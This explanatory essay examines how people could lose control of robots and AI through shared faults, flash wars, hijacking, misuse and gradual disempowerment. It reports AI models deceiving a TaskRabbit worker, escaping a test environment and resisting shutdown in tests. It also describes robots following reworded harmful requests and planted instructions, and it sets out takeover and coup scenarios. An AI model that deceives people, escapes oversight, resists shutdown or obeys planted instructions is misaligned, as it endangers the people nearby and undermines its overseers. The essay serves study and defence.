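The winner of Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoids, in 2025, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The 2026 winner finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, more than three times as fast. In August another humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under Usain Bolt's 9.58, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026).

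The robots had other help besides the mapped track, separate lane and support crew. According to The Straits Times' *Droids ran a half-marathon this weekend in record time* (2026), people controlled every robot remotely in 2025, and about three in five in 2026. One of the remote-controlled robots finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but the organisers multiplied such times by 1.2 to encourage autonomy, which raised its time to about 58 minutes. Teams could change batteries at stations along the route. Some robots tripped over kerbs or overheated until they smoked, and people had to rescue them.

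In Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026), Brooks called the race "just a stupid publicity stunt" because the robots had not shown they could move safely among people or cope with an unmapped place. Alan Fern, who trains two-legged robots at Oregon State University, credited the faster times to engineering and investment and saw no scientific advance in the walking itself. Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, thought the race marked a turning point in global interest.

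All three can be right. The race is good evidence that robot bodies improve quickly once enough companies spend money on them, but poor evidence that robots can manage without people. In 2012 the cartoonist Randall Munroe predicted that a robot revolution would end quickly because the robots would break down or get stuck against walls, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why You Should Stop Worrying About the Robot Apocalypse*. The Beijing robots were far better than any Munroe could have seen, but one still hit a barricade near the finish and needed people to help it up.

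### How one fault can reach many machines

When Singer wrote in 2009, a mistake in a factory robot's program usually affected only one factory. Robots now have much more in common. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had a million warehouse robots and a single AI model to coordinate their movements.

A fault in a shared model affects every machine that runs it. In December 2025 the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past stopped school buses. Inspecting the cars for worn parts would not have found the fault. Humanoid makers could face the same problem on a larger scale because five companies shipped 86% of all humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. One of them, AgiBot, shipped 43%. If all its robots ran the same model, a bad tendency in that model would be present in a large share of the world's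 humanoids.

A central service that works well for one robot can also fail when many robots need it at once for the same reason. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's taxis came to hundreds of dark traffic lights. They could treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many taxis did this at once that the requests piled up, and cars stood still in the middle of junctions.

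The third channel is the remote update, which can spread a fault to working machines within minutes. Hijackers could use it too. The largest accident of this kind so far involved ordinary computers, not robots.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the innermost part of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company sent its customers a small file to help the software detect new attacks. According to CrowdStrike's root-cause report, the file required the software to read 21 input values, but another part of the program supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing value crashed Windows. When the computers restarted, they loaded the same file and crashed again.

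Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing often couldn't download the correction. Staff had to go from machine to machine, start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. By July 29, about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers running the software were back online.

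Several errors combined to cause the accident. The programmers had mismatched the number of inputs, and the software had no check for a missing value. The company's tests never really used the 21st value, and the program that approved new files assumed that all 21 would be there. Because the tests and the approval program missed the same problem, having both added much less protection than it seemed to. CrowdStrike then sent the file to everyone at once instead of trying it on a few customers first. But as with the Tornado shootdown, most of these weaknesses had been in place for months, and one new file was enough to expose them.

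The update shows how quickly a single fault can reach millions of machines, but it was far from a takeover. The computers stopped working, and none of them gained power over anything or kept technicians away. People also had a clear, if tedious, way to fix them. The incident therefore wasn't a loss of control in the sense used here.

A similar update to robots could be more dangerous if it left them moving. Ten thousand delivery robots would be an expensive nuisance if they stopped, but if they kept driving and rejected commands, they would be the silent fleet from the start of this report. Designers can reduce this danger by making robots stop when they lose contact with their operators. That is sensible for a warehouse cart but not always for a driverless car, which shouldn't stop on a level crossing.

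Machines can also fail together much more easily than they can work together. The crashed computers all did the same thing at once because they had the same file. To hold power against human opposition, some machines might have to guard a power station while others carried spare parts or repaired the guards. Teams of AI agents already divide up long software tasks this way. This would be harder for robots from different makers, because many can't communicate with each other and some have no network connection.

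### Flash war

Automated systems can also worsen each other's behavior without sharing a fault or a plan. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at the Center for a New American Security, uses the term "flash war" for a conflict in which opposing automated weapons escalate faster than people can intervene. In the 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre compares such a conflict to the stock market's flash crash of May 6, 2010. Automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index down nearly 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, before the index recovered much of the loss.

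Suppose two countries have armed drones patrolling a border. A gust of wind pushes one drone across, and the other side's software classifies this as an attack and fires. The first side's drones fire back, which confirms that classification. Each system may be following its rules exactly. The designers couldn't test the two systems together, because enemies keep their software secret.

How quickly this escalates depends on whether each response is stronger or weaker than the last. If a new response comes every second and each is 10% stronger, the responses after a minute are about 300 times (1.1⁶⁰) as strong as the first shot. If each is 10% weaker, they are only 0.2% as strong. These figures are invented, but the Patriot crew had roughly a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, and that would be far too long if responses grew this fast.

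The flash crash ended partly because the exchange that traded the key futures contract automatically paused trading for five seconds, which was long enough for buyers to return. Scharre worries that nobody has the authority to pause a war. Rivals could agree on limits in advance, or keep people in charge of the decision to open fire, but either side might fear being slower than the other.

A flash war could kill a huge number of people, especially if the countries had nuclear weapons. It would be an odd kind of takeover, though, because the drones would have no power over anyone once they ran out of ammunition. Physical weapons also take time to reach their targets and return to base, so the cycle would probably be slower than in a market. The main danger is that an accident between machines could start a war that people then continued.

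### Could people still stop them?

In 2009 and 2014, people had no reason to think that an ordinary machine would resist being switched off. Some AI models have since resisted in tests, but a battery-powered robot eventually runs out of charge. Unitree's G1 runs for about two hours, so people could wait for it to stop, as long as they controlled the chargers.

People also have the advantage of numbers. If all of the world's five million industrial robots had to be switched off by hand, and each took a technician ten minutes, the work would take about 833,000 hours. A workforce of 100,000 technicians could finish it in a little over eight hours. This estimate holds only if the robots don't interfere and people know which machines are faulty. CrowdStrike's customers needed days to recover from its faulty 2024 update, partly because some computers were hard to reach or had encrypted disks.

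Barez argues that robots need safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. But a brake is little help if people hesitate to use it. A city that relied on robots for food deliveries and hospital laundry would be reluctant to stop them all, particularly if only a few had malfunctioned.

### Power, repair and manufacture

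Singer illustrated this dependence with a drone that needed fuelling, but recharging was never the hard part for smaller robots. Grey Walter's robot "tortoises", built in Bristol around 1950, could return to a hutch to recharge. UBTECH says its Walker S2 can now change its own battery within three minutes. But the robot takes the fresh battery from a charging station, which relies on an electricity grid that people still run.

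Robots are further from repairing themselves. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University demonstrated simple bar-shaped robots that could join up, absorb parts from their surroundings and replace a failed piece. But these were purpose-built magnetic modules, whereas a Walker S2 has motors, sensors, wiring and computer chips that can all fail. MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026), a report on UBTECH's new factory, notes that the robot still needs maintenance and repairs. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot, which had built 20,000 robots by September 2026, calls long-term maintenance a separate challenge from mass production.

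A fleet without repairs would keep shrinking. If 5% of the ten thousand delivery robots broke down each week and nobody fixed or replaced them, about 700 would still be running after a year. At 1% a week, about 5,900 would be left. A rogue fleet would therefore be a temporary problem unless the machines could also get spare parts or new robots.

Factories where robots build robots have existed for decades. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a plant that the Japanese company FANUC opened in 1981, which ran without people for one or two of its three daily shifts. By 2001, FANUC's factory was making 50 robots a day and could run untended for up to 30 days, according to an estimate in Machine Design's *Barely There*. FANUC's web page *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes a building where cabinets for robot controllers have been cut, bent, welded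 and painted automatically since 2000. So part of this condition had already been met for two decades when Brooks dismissed the danger in 2002.

UBTECH opened its factory in the Chinese city of Liuzhou in September 2026. MixNews reports a planned capacity of over 10,000 robots a year, with one leaving the line about every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000 robots would take about 1,700 hours, so the plan seems to require only roughly one eight-hour shift each working day. UBTECH uses some of its own robots there but hasn't disclosed how much of the work they do. Even at its planned capacity, the plant would make about 190 robots a week, too few to replace the 500 that would break down in the first week of the 5% example.

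Analysts quoted in Fakti.bg's *До пет години ще се появи първата автомобилна фабрика без хора* (2026) expect the first car factory without workers by about 2030, though people would still handle design, maintenance and software supervision.

FANUC's plant could run for a month with nobody inside, but it still depended on people to deliver the parts beforehand and come back later. A robot population that could replace itself would also need mines, refineries, chip factories, power stations and transport, and a missing bearing or chip could stop the whole process. Robots have made much more progress on individual steps than on the complete chain, so self-sufficiency is probably still the condition furthest from being met.

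### Does a takeover need robots at all?

Many people who worry about AI think robots could come last in a takeover. A capable AI could copy itself to other computers, earn or steal money, and get people to do the physical work by paying or deceiving them. It could buy robots once it had the means. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story like this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is about economic growth, but it describes a similar order of events, in which AI first directs human workers and fully automated robot factories come later.

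There is some evidence for the early steps. In a safety test published in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to persuade a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots. Researchers had helped set up the task. OpenAI's models went further in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, when they got out of their test environment without permission. In both cases, the models were far from running a company in secret for years, let alone a country.

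Even Munroe, who was sceptical of a robot takeover, saw that software might deceive people into acting for it. Smithsonian Magazine quotes his point that people have to turn the keys to launch nuclear weapons, but computers could give those people false information. Only some of them would refuse the order. Munroe also thought people might resort to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to defeat the machines by destroying electronic circuits.

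One objection to this view is that software runs on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Automatic systems handled nearly all of them, and significant manual intervention was needed only three times. But today people still have to replace dead chips. An AI that killed the technicians, grid engineers and chip makers would soon stop working, so any AI able to plan ahead would have a strong reason not to kill them.

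This is a better argument against extinction than against takeover. Kings have always depended on farmers, but farmers rarely ruled. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that people who had permanently lost power might still be prosperous. Those people could keep repairing the data centres because it was their job. Their work would give them power only if they noticed what had happened and enough of them were willing to stop at the same time.

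Machines' physical dependence on people protects people best against a sudden, open attack, because they would know whom to refuse to work for. It protects them much less against an AI that hides its aims and pays good wages. The risk of an accidental takeover therefore depends less on the number of robots than on whether people would recognise the problem while the machines still needed their labour.

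## Is deliberate misuse an easier route?

Somebody who wants a robot to do harm doesn't have to wait for its safeguards to fail by chance. Suppose that one situation in a million defeats every safeguard on a delivery robot. If the robot meets 1,000 situations at random, the chance that at least one of them is the dangerous kind is

1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%. An attacker can go looking for that situation instead. With a copy of the software and a simulator that tries 10,000 situations a day, even a blind search would take only about 100 days on average, and the company would see nothing unusual in the meantime.

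The gap is much smaller for a large fleet. If the company's ten thousand robots each meet 100 situations a day, the fleet meets a million, and there is a 63% chance that at least one robot meets the dangerous kind on the first day. But such failures would happen one at a time, on random streets, and the company could fix the flaw once it had seen what happened. An attacker could keep the flaw secret and use it on every robot on the same night. Misuse is therefore easier partly because an attacker can find the flaw sooner and partly because they can make many robots fail together, as a shared cause does.

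### What holds attackers back

A deliberate attack also requires several steps to succeed. Attackers are few, they need access to the robots and the skill to exploit it, and they face defenders who watch for them and repair flaws. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a capable group tries to seize the delivery fleet in a given year, a 40% chance that it gets access, a 50% chance that it then finds a flaw that works, and a 30% chance that it acts before the company stops it. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance that the group seizes the fleet that year. An employee with a grudge would be more dangerous, because employees already have access and know the defences. If that raised the chance of getting access to 100% and the chance of acting in time to 60%, the result would be 15%.

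Most attackers also want to keep control of what they take. A robot that obeys nobody is worth little to a thief, and an army wants weapons that stop on command. If only one group in twenty was willing to let the robots operate under nobody's control, the 3% would fall to 0.15%. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate how misuse could be fairly likely while a loss of control by everyone stayed rare.

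It therefore matters which kind of misuse people have in mind. The four main kinds differ in who loses control:

| Form of misuse | Does the operator lose control? | Does the public? | Who has control afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking robots | Yes | Usually not, though people nearby are in danger | The hijacker |
| Talking an AI-driven robot into harmful acts | Briefly, if an outsider does the talking | Usually not, though people nearby are in danger | Usually the operator |
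| Seizing power with loyal machines | No | Yes | The people who seized power |
| Releasing an autonomous system on purpose | Yes, by choice | Yes, if nobody can stop it | Nobody, or the machines |

Only a release could lead directly to a takeover by machines.

### Hijacked robots

The best evidence that outsiders can hijack robots comes from security researchers. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a weakness in the wireless setup of four Unitree models, the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby without further action by the attacker. The magazine knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. The Spanish cybersecurity agency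 INCIBE's database entry, *CVE-2025-35027*, rates the vulnerability's severity at 7.3 out of 10.

Makris and Finisterre had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after they went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot, but Makris warned that an attacker could also secretly stop a robot from accepting new software. Hijackers who did this to a whole fleet could cause a lasting loss of control, but the owner of a single G1 could wait for the battery to run out.

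In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published two new ways to take over the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) reported that owners had no confirmed fix yet. Unitree responded faster this time. It had already closed a related hole in its cloud service in July, and it released new robot software on September 1, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Laflamme hadn't checked whether the update worked. He also believed that one hacked G1 could infect another, but he had tested this on only two robots in one room.

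A weakness in the Vision 60, a robot dog made by Ghost Robotics for armed forces and security teams, comes closer to loss of control. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that an attacker on the robot's local network could cut off the real operator and prevent them from regaining command. INCIBE's advisory listed no fix. The attacker would first need access to that network, which is presumably harder to get at a military base than in a shopping centre.

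A group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference has started a database of security flaws. Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, an attacker could exploit 167 over a network without logging in, and the group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety. The group could confirm fixes for only 127, or about half, compared with 90% for AI software. The database covers only flaws that somebody found and disclosed, so the figures don't show how many robots are vulnerable or how often criminals attack them.

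AI is also reducing the skill that attackers need. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) lists 38 findings that an AI tool made in three consumer robots, including a lawnmower and a powered exoskeleton, and rates 16 as critical. A few findings were breaches of regulations rather than software flaws, and some had no working demonstration. One critical finding was that all of the maker's lawnmowers used the same login details, so anyone who learned them from one machine had a way into the rest. Defenders can use the same kind of tool, starting before the robots go on sale. But a company that takes months to answer a warning will get little benefit from finding flaws faster.

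### Talking a robot into harmful acts

Attackers can also try to persuade an AI-driven robot. Fazl Barez, the Oxford researcher who argued for physical emergency brakes, has described tests in which robots refused blunt commands, such as to hit a person, but carried out dangerous requests once somebody reworded them. In one test, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as good places for a bomb.

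*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), which Barez co-wrote, is the research paper behind this account. It argues that robots need safeguards that take account of context, because pouring hot water is fine over a mug and dangerous over a hand. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) makes clear that the tests came from earlier work by George Pappas and others, which the paper cites. In that 2024 work, attacks on a self-driving model, a wheeled robot and a Unitree robot dog often had a 100% success rate.

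The language models in those tests are now several generations old, but newer ones also often comply with harmful requests. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven recent models five harmful tasks, such as stabbing a doll or putting a can of compressed air on a burner. When a user asked in text for instructions, the models refused 73% of the time. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they refused only 18% to 25% of the time, depending on how they controlled it. Six of the models then ran a real two-armed robot. They refused in 18% of 612 trials when choosing positions for the gripper, and three of them refused in 41% of 252 trials when setting the angles of the joints. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

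Ignorance explains part of this. In the 174 runs where a model agreed to heat the can, the model never mentioned pressure, fire or an explosion. The models were told exactly what the objects were, though. They refused to put a lithium power bank in water in 68 of 70 text samples, but in none of the trials where they controlled a simulated robot. Sun and colleagues conclude that safety training in text doesn't carry over reliably to action. The study used only one wording for each task, and it measured refusals, not how much damage the robots would have done.

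In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave three models 36 tasks with a robot arm, mostly in simulation, and counted how often each task ended in harm. In some tasks the user meant well but had overlooked a danger, in some the user wanted to cause harm, and in others a third party had planted instructions, for example in an email. No model refused anything or asked for confirmation.

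| Model and setting | Well-meaning user | Malicious user | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 71% | 50% | 91% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 76% | 63% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 94% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 82% | 71% | 82% |

In four of the five settings, tasks from well-meaning users ended in harm more often than tasks from malicious ones. The difference may not mean much, because there were only seven or eight malicious tasks per setting, so a single task changes the malicious percentage by at least 12 points. Sun and Zhang built every scene to be hazardous, so these percentages don't measure how often robots do harm in ordinary use. They repeated five of the tasks once each on a real robot arm, and all five ended badly, though three of them only involved drawing or writing something offensive.

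Still, the results suggest that malice doesn't always make harm easier to cause. A malicious user has little advantage if the robot will also pour water over a circuit board for someone who hasn't noticed the board. Intent matters more when the harm requires a particular target or a lasting change. Some of the planted messages got the AI to change the arm's settings, and the changes would have carried over to later jobs. These changes restricted the arm's movement, but an attacker who could change settings might change the ones that let people intervene.

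According to GRASP Lab, Robey and colleagues recommend three defences: explicit rules for the AI, safety checks at several stages, and training data that includes information about safety. The rules and the training depend on the model that the attacker is trying to fool, so the checks will help most if they don't depend on it.

### Loyal machines and the seizure of power

People who seize a country have always needed many others to go along with it. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection.

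The argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers to use force, officials to run the government, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these groups can refuse, so a ruler needs at least their tolerance. If machines could do the same jobs at least as well, a ruler could manage without it. Software could take over much of the officials' work, but replacing the soldiers would require drones and other robots. A machine would refuse an illegal order only if somebody had built or trained it to do so.

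Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could openly make an AI workforce loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI that others then use, for example in an army. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers. The three researchers think the most likely plotters are heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They also think such a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

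One objection is that a ruler with a robot army would still need technicians, who could refuse to work. That is some protection, but a few thousand technicians would be much easier to bribe or threaten than an army of several hundred thousand, and they wouldn't be armed. The objection is stronger for the next few years, while robots that could replace soldiers on the ground are scarce.

Another objection is that the plotters' opponents would have AI too. If parliament, the courts and rival commanders all had systems of similar quality, a loyal AI workforce would give nobody a decisive advantage. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would largely agree, which is why they worry about exclusive access. They want developers to share powerful capabilities among several institutions, check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and make sure that military AI follows the law. Whether governments would put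 these safeguards in place in time depends on politics, and the people best placed to do so include some of the most likely plotters.

In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin is more sceptical about the worst outcome. He rates a permanent worldwide dictatorship built on AI as low in plausibility, because totalitarian states are rare and a modest rise in authoritarianism seems more likely. He rates war caused or worsened by AI as moderately plausible. Martin admits that his scores are based on intuition. They also concern control of the whole world, which is much harder to achieve than a coup in one country, so the two positions are compatible.

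Unlike an accident, a seizure of power could become easier with better engineering. The plotters need machines that do exactly what their owners tell them, and engineers trying to prevent accidents want the same thing. Work on reliable control could therefore reduce the risk of accidents but increase the risk of a seizure of power, unless it also settles whose orders the machines should refuse.

### Releasing a system on purpose

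In *Unethical Research* (2016), Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy considered how someone might deliberately create a malevolent AI. They pointed out that computer-security researchers publish attacks so that defenders can prepare, while AI safety researchers had published almost nothing similar. The possible culprits they listed included armies, governments, companies, criminals and doomsday cults. They thought secret source code and a lack of outside oversight would make such a project easier.

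In April 2023 an anonymous user made a crude attempt at deliberate misuse by setting up ChaosGPT, an autonomous program built on OpenAI's models, and giving it the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web for information about nuclear weapons, posted threats on Twitter and achieved nothing. AI has become far more capable since then, so the episode is poor evidence of what such a system could do, but it is decent evidence that when enough people have access to a tool, at least one will ask it to do something terrible, if only as a joke.

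The calculation for rare situations also applies to people who would deliberately cause harm. Suppose one person in a million would release a dangerous system if they had one. If 1,000 people have access, the chance that at least one would release it is about 0.1%. If ten million have access, it is practically certain that someone would, and the expected number is ten. The number of people with access therefore matters at least as much as how rare such people are. But if ten million people had a system, defenders would probably have it too, along with more powerful systems that developers had not released. The worst case would be a stolen or leaked system that few defenders had.

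### A precedent from nanotechnology

Nanotechnology engineers have debated whether machines could run out of control by accident or only by design. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler warned that microscopic self-copying machines might spread like pollen and consume the living world, a scenario later called grey goo. In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that manufacturing did not require such machines. They said a desktop factory would work better, with specialised machines that stay in fixed places and pass parts along conveyor belts. In their view, runaway replicators would appear only if somebody set out to make them.

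Freitas (2006) wrote in *Molecular Manufacturing* that there was "absolutely no risk" of creating grey goo by accident. To survive in the wild, a tiny replicator would need five abilities: moving around, protecting itself from its surroundings, carrying its own blueprints and a computer to read them, breaking down whatever raw material it found, and building copies of itself. A desktop factory has no use for most of these, and each would be hard to add. Freitas could not rule out that somebody would one day combine them deliberately, and noted that skilled writers of computer viruses often published their code for anyone to use.

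This is close to Yann LeCun's claim that people would have to design an existential threat explicitly. The argument works for nanotechnology because the dangerous abilities are expensive, unhelpful to the product and absent unless an engineer adds them. None of that is clearly true of trained AI systems. Companies want robots that move around, recharge themselves, plan ahead and keep going when something gets in the way. Developers also don't install a trained system's tendencies one by one. The models that learned to write insecure code also began to misbehave in other areas, though nobody had trained them to.

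The precedent is more useful for robots' bodies. A training error might give a robot a bad objective, but it could not supply the mines, refineries and chip factories needed to build more robots. If robots ever become able to reproduce without human help, it will be because many companies have worked towards it for years, though perhaps with no harmful intent. In that respect robots differ from grey goo. The comparison is also between two sets of untested arguments. Nobody has built a nanotechnological replicator, by accident or on purpose, so we don't know whether Drexler and Phoenix were right.

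### When the routes mix

In the 2019 debate, Yoshua Bengio worried about greedy people as well as mistaken engineers. People greedy for power usually want to keep it, so they are unlikely to release a machine that obeys nobody. But they might take risks that others would not. Suppose a general believes there is a 90% chance of controlling a new autonomous weapon and winning a war with it. The general might use it because most of the benefits of success would go to the general, while everybody would share the harm from failure. If the weapon then escaped command, the loss of control would be accidental, even though the general took the risk deliberately.

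A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* made a similar point about seizing power. People who used AI to overthrow a government would have to trust it with a great deal of power, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check, since the plan was to do without them. A hidden fault in the AI's objectives would then be most likely to cause harm. The coup would remove the soldiers and officials who might have refused a ruler's orders and might also have stopped the machines.

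Software weapons have already spread beyond their makers' control. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, but by September 2010 it had also infected roughly 100,000 computers around the world. It did little damage to most of them because its designers had restricted the sabotage to a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. They had also set a date after which it would stop spreading.

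The Morris worm of 1988 had worse safeguards. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a program to spread quietly between computers on the early internet. It was supposed to check whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would fake the answer to keep it out, so he made it install another copy one time in seven regardless. This was often enough that the copies piled up and overwhelmed an estimated 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network, and Morris could not call them back.

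A worm that spread between robots could go wrong in the same way. The attacker might want only to show that a manufacturer had ignored a warning, and might block software updates so that the company couldn't hide the evidence. If the worm then spread further than expected, the attacker would accidentally lose control of robots that had been deliberately taken from their owners.

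## Could competition lead to loss of control without error or malice?

People could also give up control of machines through a series of sensible decisions. Suppose the delivery company's robots always work as designed, nobody wants to harm anyone, and the company has several competitors.

At first, a human dispatcher at the company takes ten minutes to plan one robot's route for the day, and a supervisor spends one minute checking it. Then a competitor buys software that plans a route in a second, and cuts its prices. The company has to buy the software too or lose its customers.

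The supervisor's check now affects costs much more. When each route took eleven minutes, dropping the check would have let the company plan 10% more routes in the same time. With the software, each route takes 61 seconds, 60 of them for the check, so dropping it would let the company plan 61 times as many. Keeping the check now looks wasteful, even though it is as useful as ever.

After the company drops the check, the skills fade as dispatchers leave and nobody trains to replace them. Bringing the check back would then do little good, because the supervisor would no longer know what a good route looked like. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for an early form of this loss, in which people and companies stop investing in human skills because they expect machines to take over the work.

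Finally, competition leads to passive loss of control. The managers can still switch the system off, but doing so would be too disruptive because nobody could plan ten thousand routes by hand the next morning.

### Why rivals may not keep their human checks

Two rivals might both want to keep a person in charge and still fail to do so. Suppose two hostile armies are each deciding whether a person must approve every strike by their armed drones. If only one army drops approval, it gains 10 points (the numbers here are invented) from its greater speed, and the slower army loses 10. If both drop it, neither has an advantage. But each army that drops approval also makes an accidental war more likely, which takes 6 points from each side.

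| | Army B keeps approval | Army B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Army A keeps approval** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −16, B: 4 |
| **Army A drops approval** | A: 4, B: −16 | A: −12, B: −12 |

Army A gains 4 by dropping approval, whatever army B does. It gets 4 instead of 0 if B keeps approval, and −12 instead of −16 if B drops it. The same is true for B, so both drop approval and end up with −12, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither general has miscalculated or wants a war, but each ignores the cost of 6 that dropping approval imposes on the other side.

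The dilemma arises only when machines are good enough to give an army an advantage that outweighs its own share of the danger. If the risk of accidental war lowered each side's payoff by 11 instead of 6, neither army would stop requiring human approval, because the extra speed wouldn't be worth it. They would also keep the requirement if the machines chose targets badly.

A penalty of 5 for dropping approval would be enough to change both armies' decisions. A regulator could impose that penalty on two companies, but nobody can reliably impose it on two armies. Each army could instead threaten to drop approval permanently if the other did. An army that cheated would then gain 4 once and lose 12 in every later round. This works only if each side can tell whether the other has dropped approval. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs human approval may look exactly like one that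 doesn't.

### How the idea developed

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, made an early version of the argument in the 1997 book *March of the Machines*. Warwick thought that economic incentives would drive automation, and that arms races would make it hard for armies to resist giving their robots more and more autonomy. He considered a machine takeover almost inevitable. But competition was only part of his argument, which also relied on machines modifying themselves and gradually acquiring a will to survive. According to the blurb, robots would have the brain power of cats within five years, which proved too early. The historian of science John Durant replied in the *New Statesman* that computers were expressions of human power, because people used computers and not the other way round.

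In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*, which describes a slower and less dramatic process that he called "going out with a whimper". Machines can learn by trial and error to achieve anything that people can easily measure. Reported crimes are much easier to count than prevented ones, and a company's profit is much easier to measure than its value to customers. As machines get better at improving the measured numbers, those numbers become a worse guide to what people want. Automated policing might eventually lower the number of complaints by suppressing them. People would notice and fix some of these problems until the system became too complicated for them to understand.

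This version involves a kind of error, since the machines, like Stuart Russell's coffee robot, have the wrong objectives. But no particular engineer has been careless. A company that waited for a good measure of customers' real interests would lose business to one that maximised sales.

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguished decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her 2035 scenario, deepfakes, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and unstable markets erode trust and security before an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents.

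Accumulative risk only partly overlaps with the economic route. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes criminals and repressive governments, so it is partly about misuse, and it ends in a collapse that need not leave machines in power. Its most useful idea for the economic route is that the dangerous period can be long and uneventful. Chin illustrates this with the 2010 flash crash, which came after traders had spent years handing their work over to algorithms.

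### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues gave the fullest account of the economic route in 2025. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people control them explicitly, by voting, striking or refusing to buy something. The less visible reason is that both have always depended on people's work, so they could not neglect people's needs too badly for too long.

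Their example is a cup of coffee. Customers can buy one because farmers, drivers and baristas benefit from supplying it, and the customers have money mainly because they work too. Pay for work has made up about 60% of the US economy for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If machines did most of the work, most people would lose their wages, and businesses would lose a reason to make what people want. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would also depend less on its citizens' cooperation.

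The result could be mild or terrible. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford to live. Neither outcome requires any AI to seek power or machines to conspire.

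People keep some influence as long as an economy or an army needs them for physical work, so the current shortage of capable robots also slows loss of control through economic competition.

People could lose control of machines even if every machine always obeyed its owner. Drivers in a traffic jam can't end the jam, even though each has full control of a car. Similarly, if each company's machines did exactly what that company asked, there might still be nobody who could change what all the companies' machines did together.

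### Can people keep control through law and politics?

The police can usually clear a traffic jam, though, because they have authority over all the drivers. Owners, voters and courts would keep similar powers as machines took over more work. Shareholders could sack a chief executive who delegated too much to machines, and parliaments could require a human decision in matters such as policing or war.

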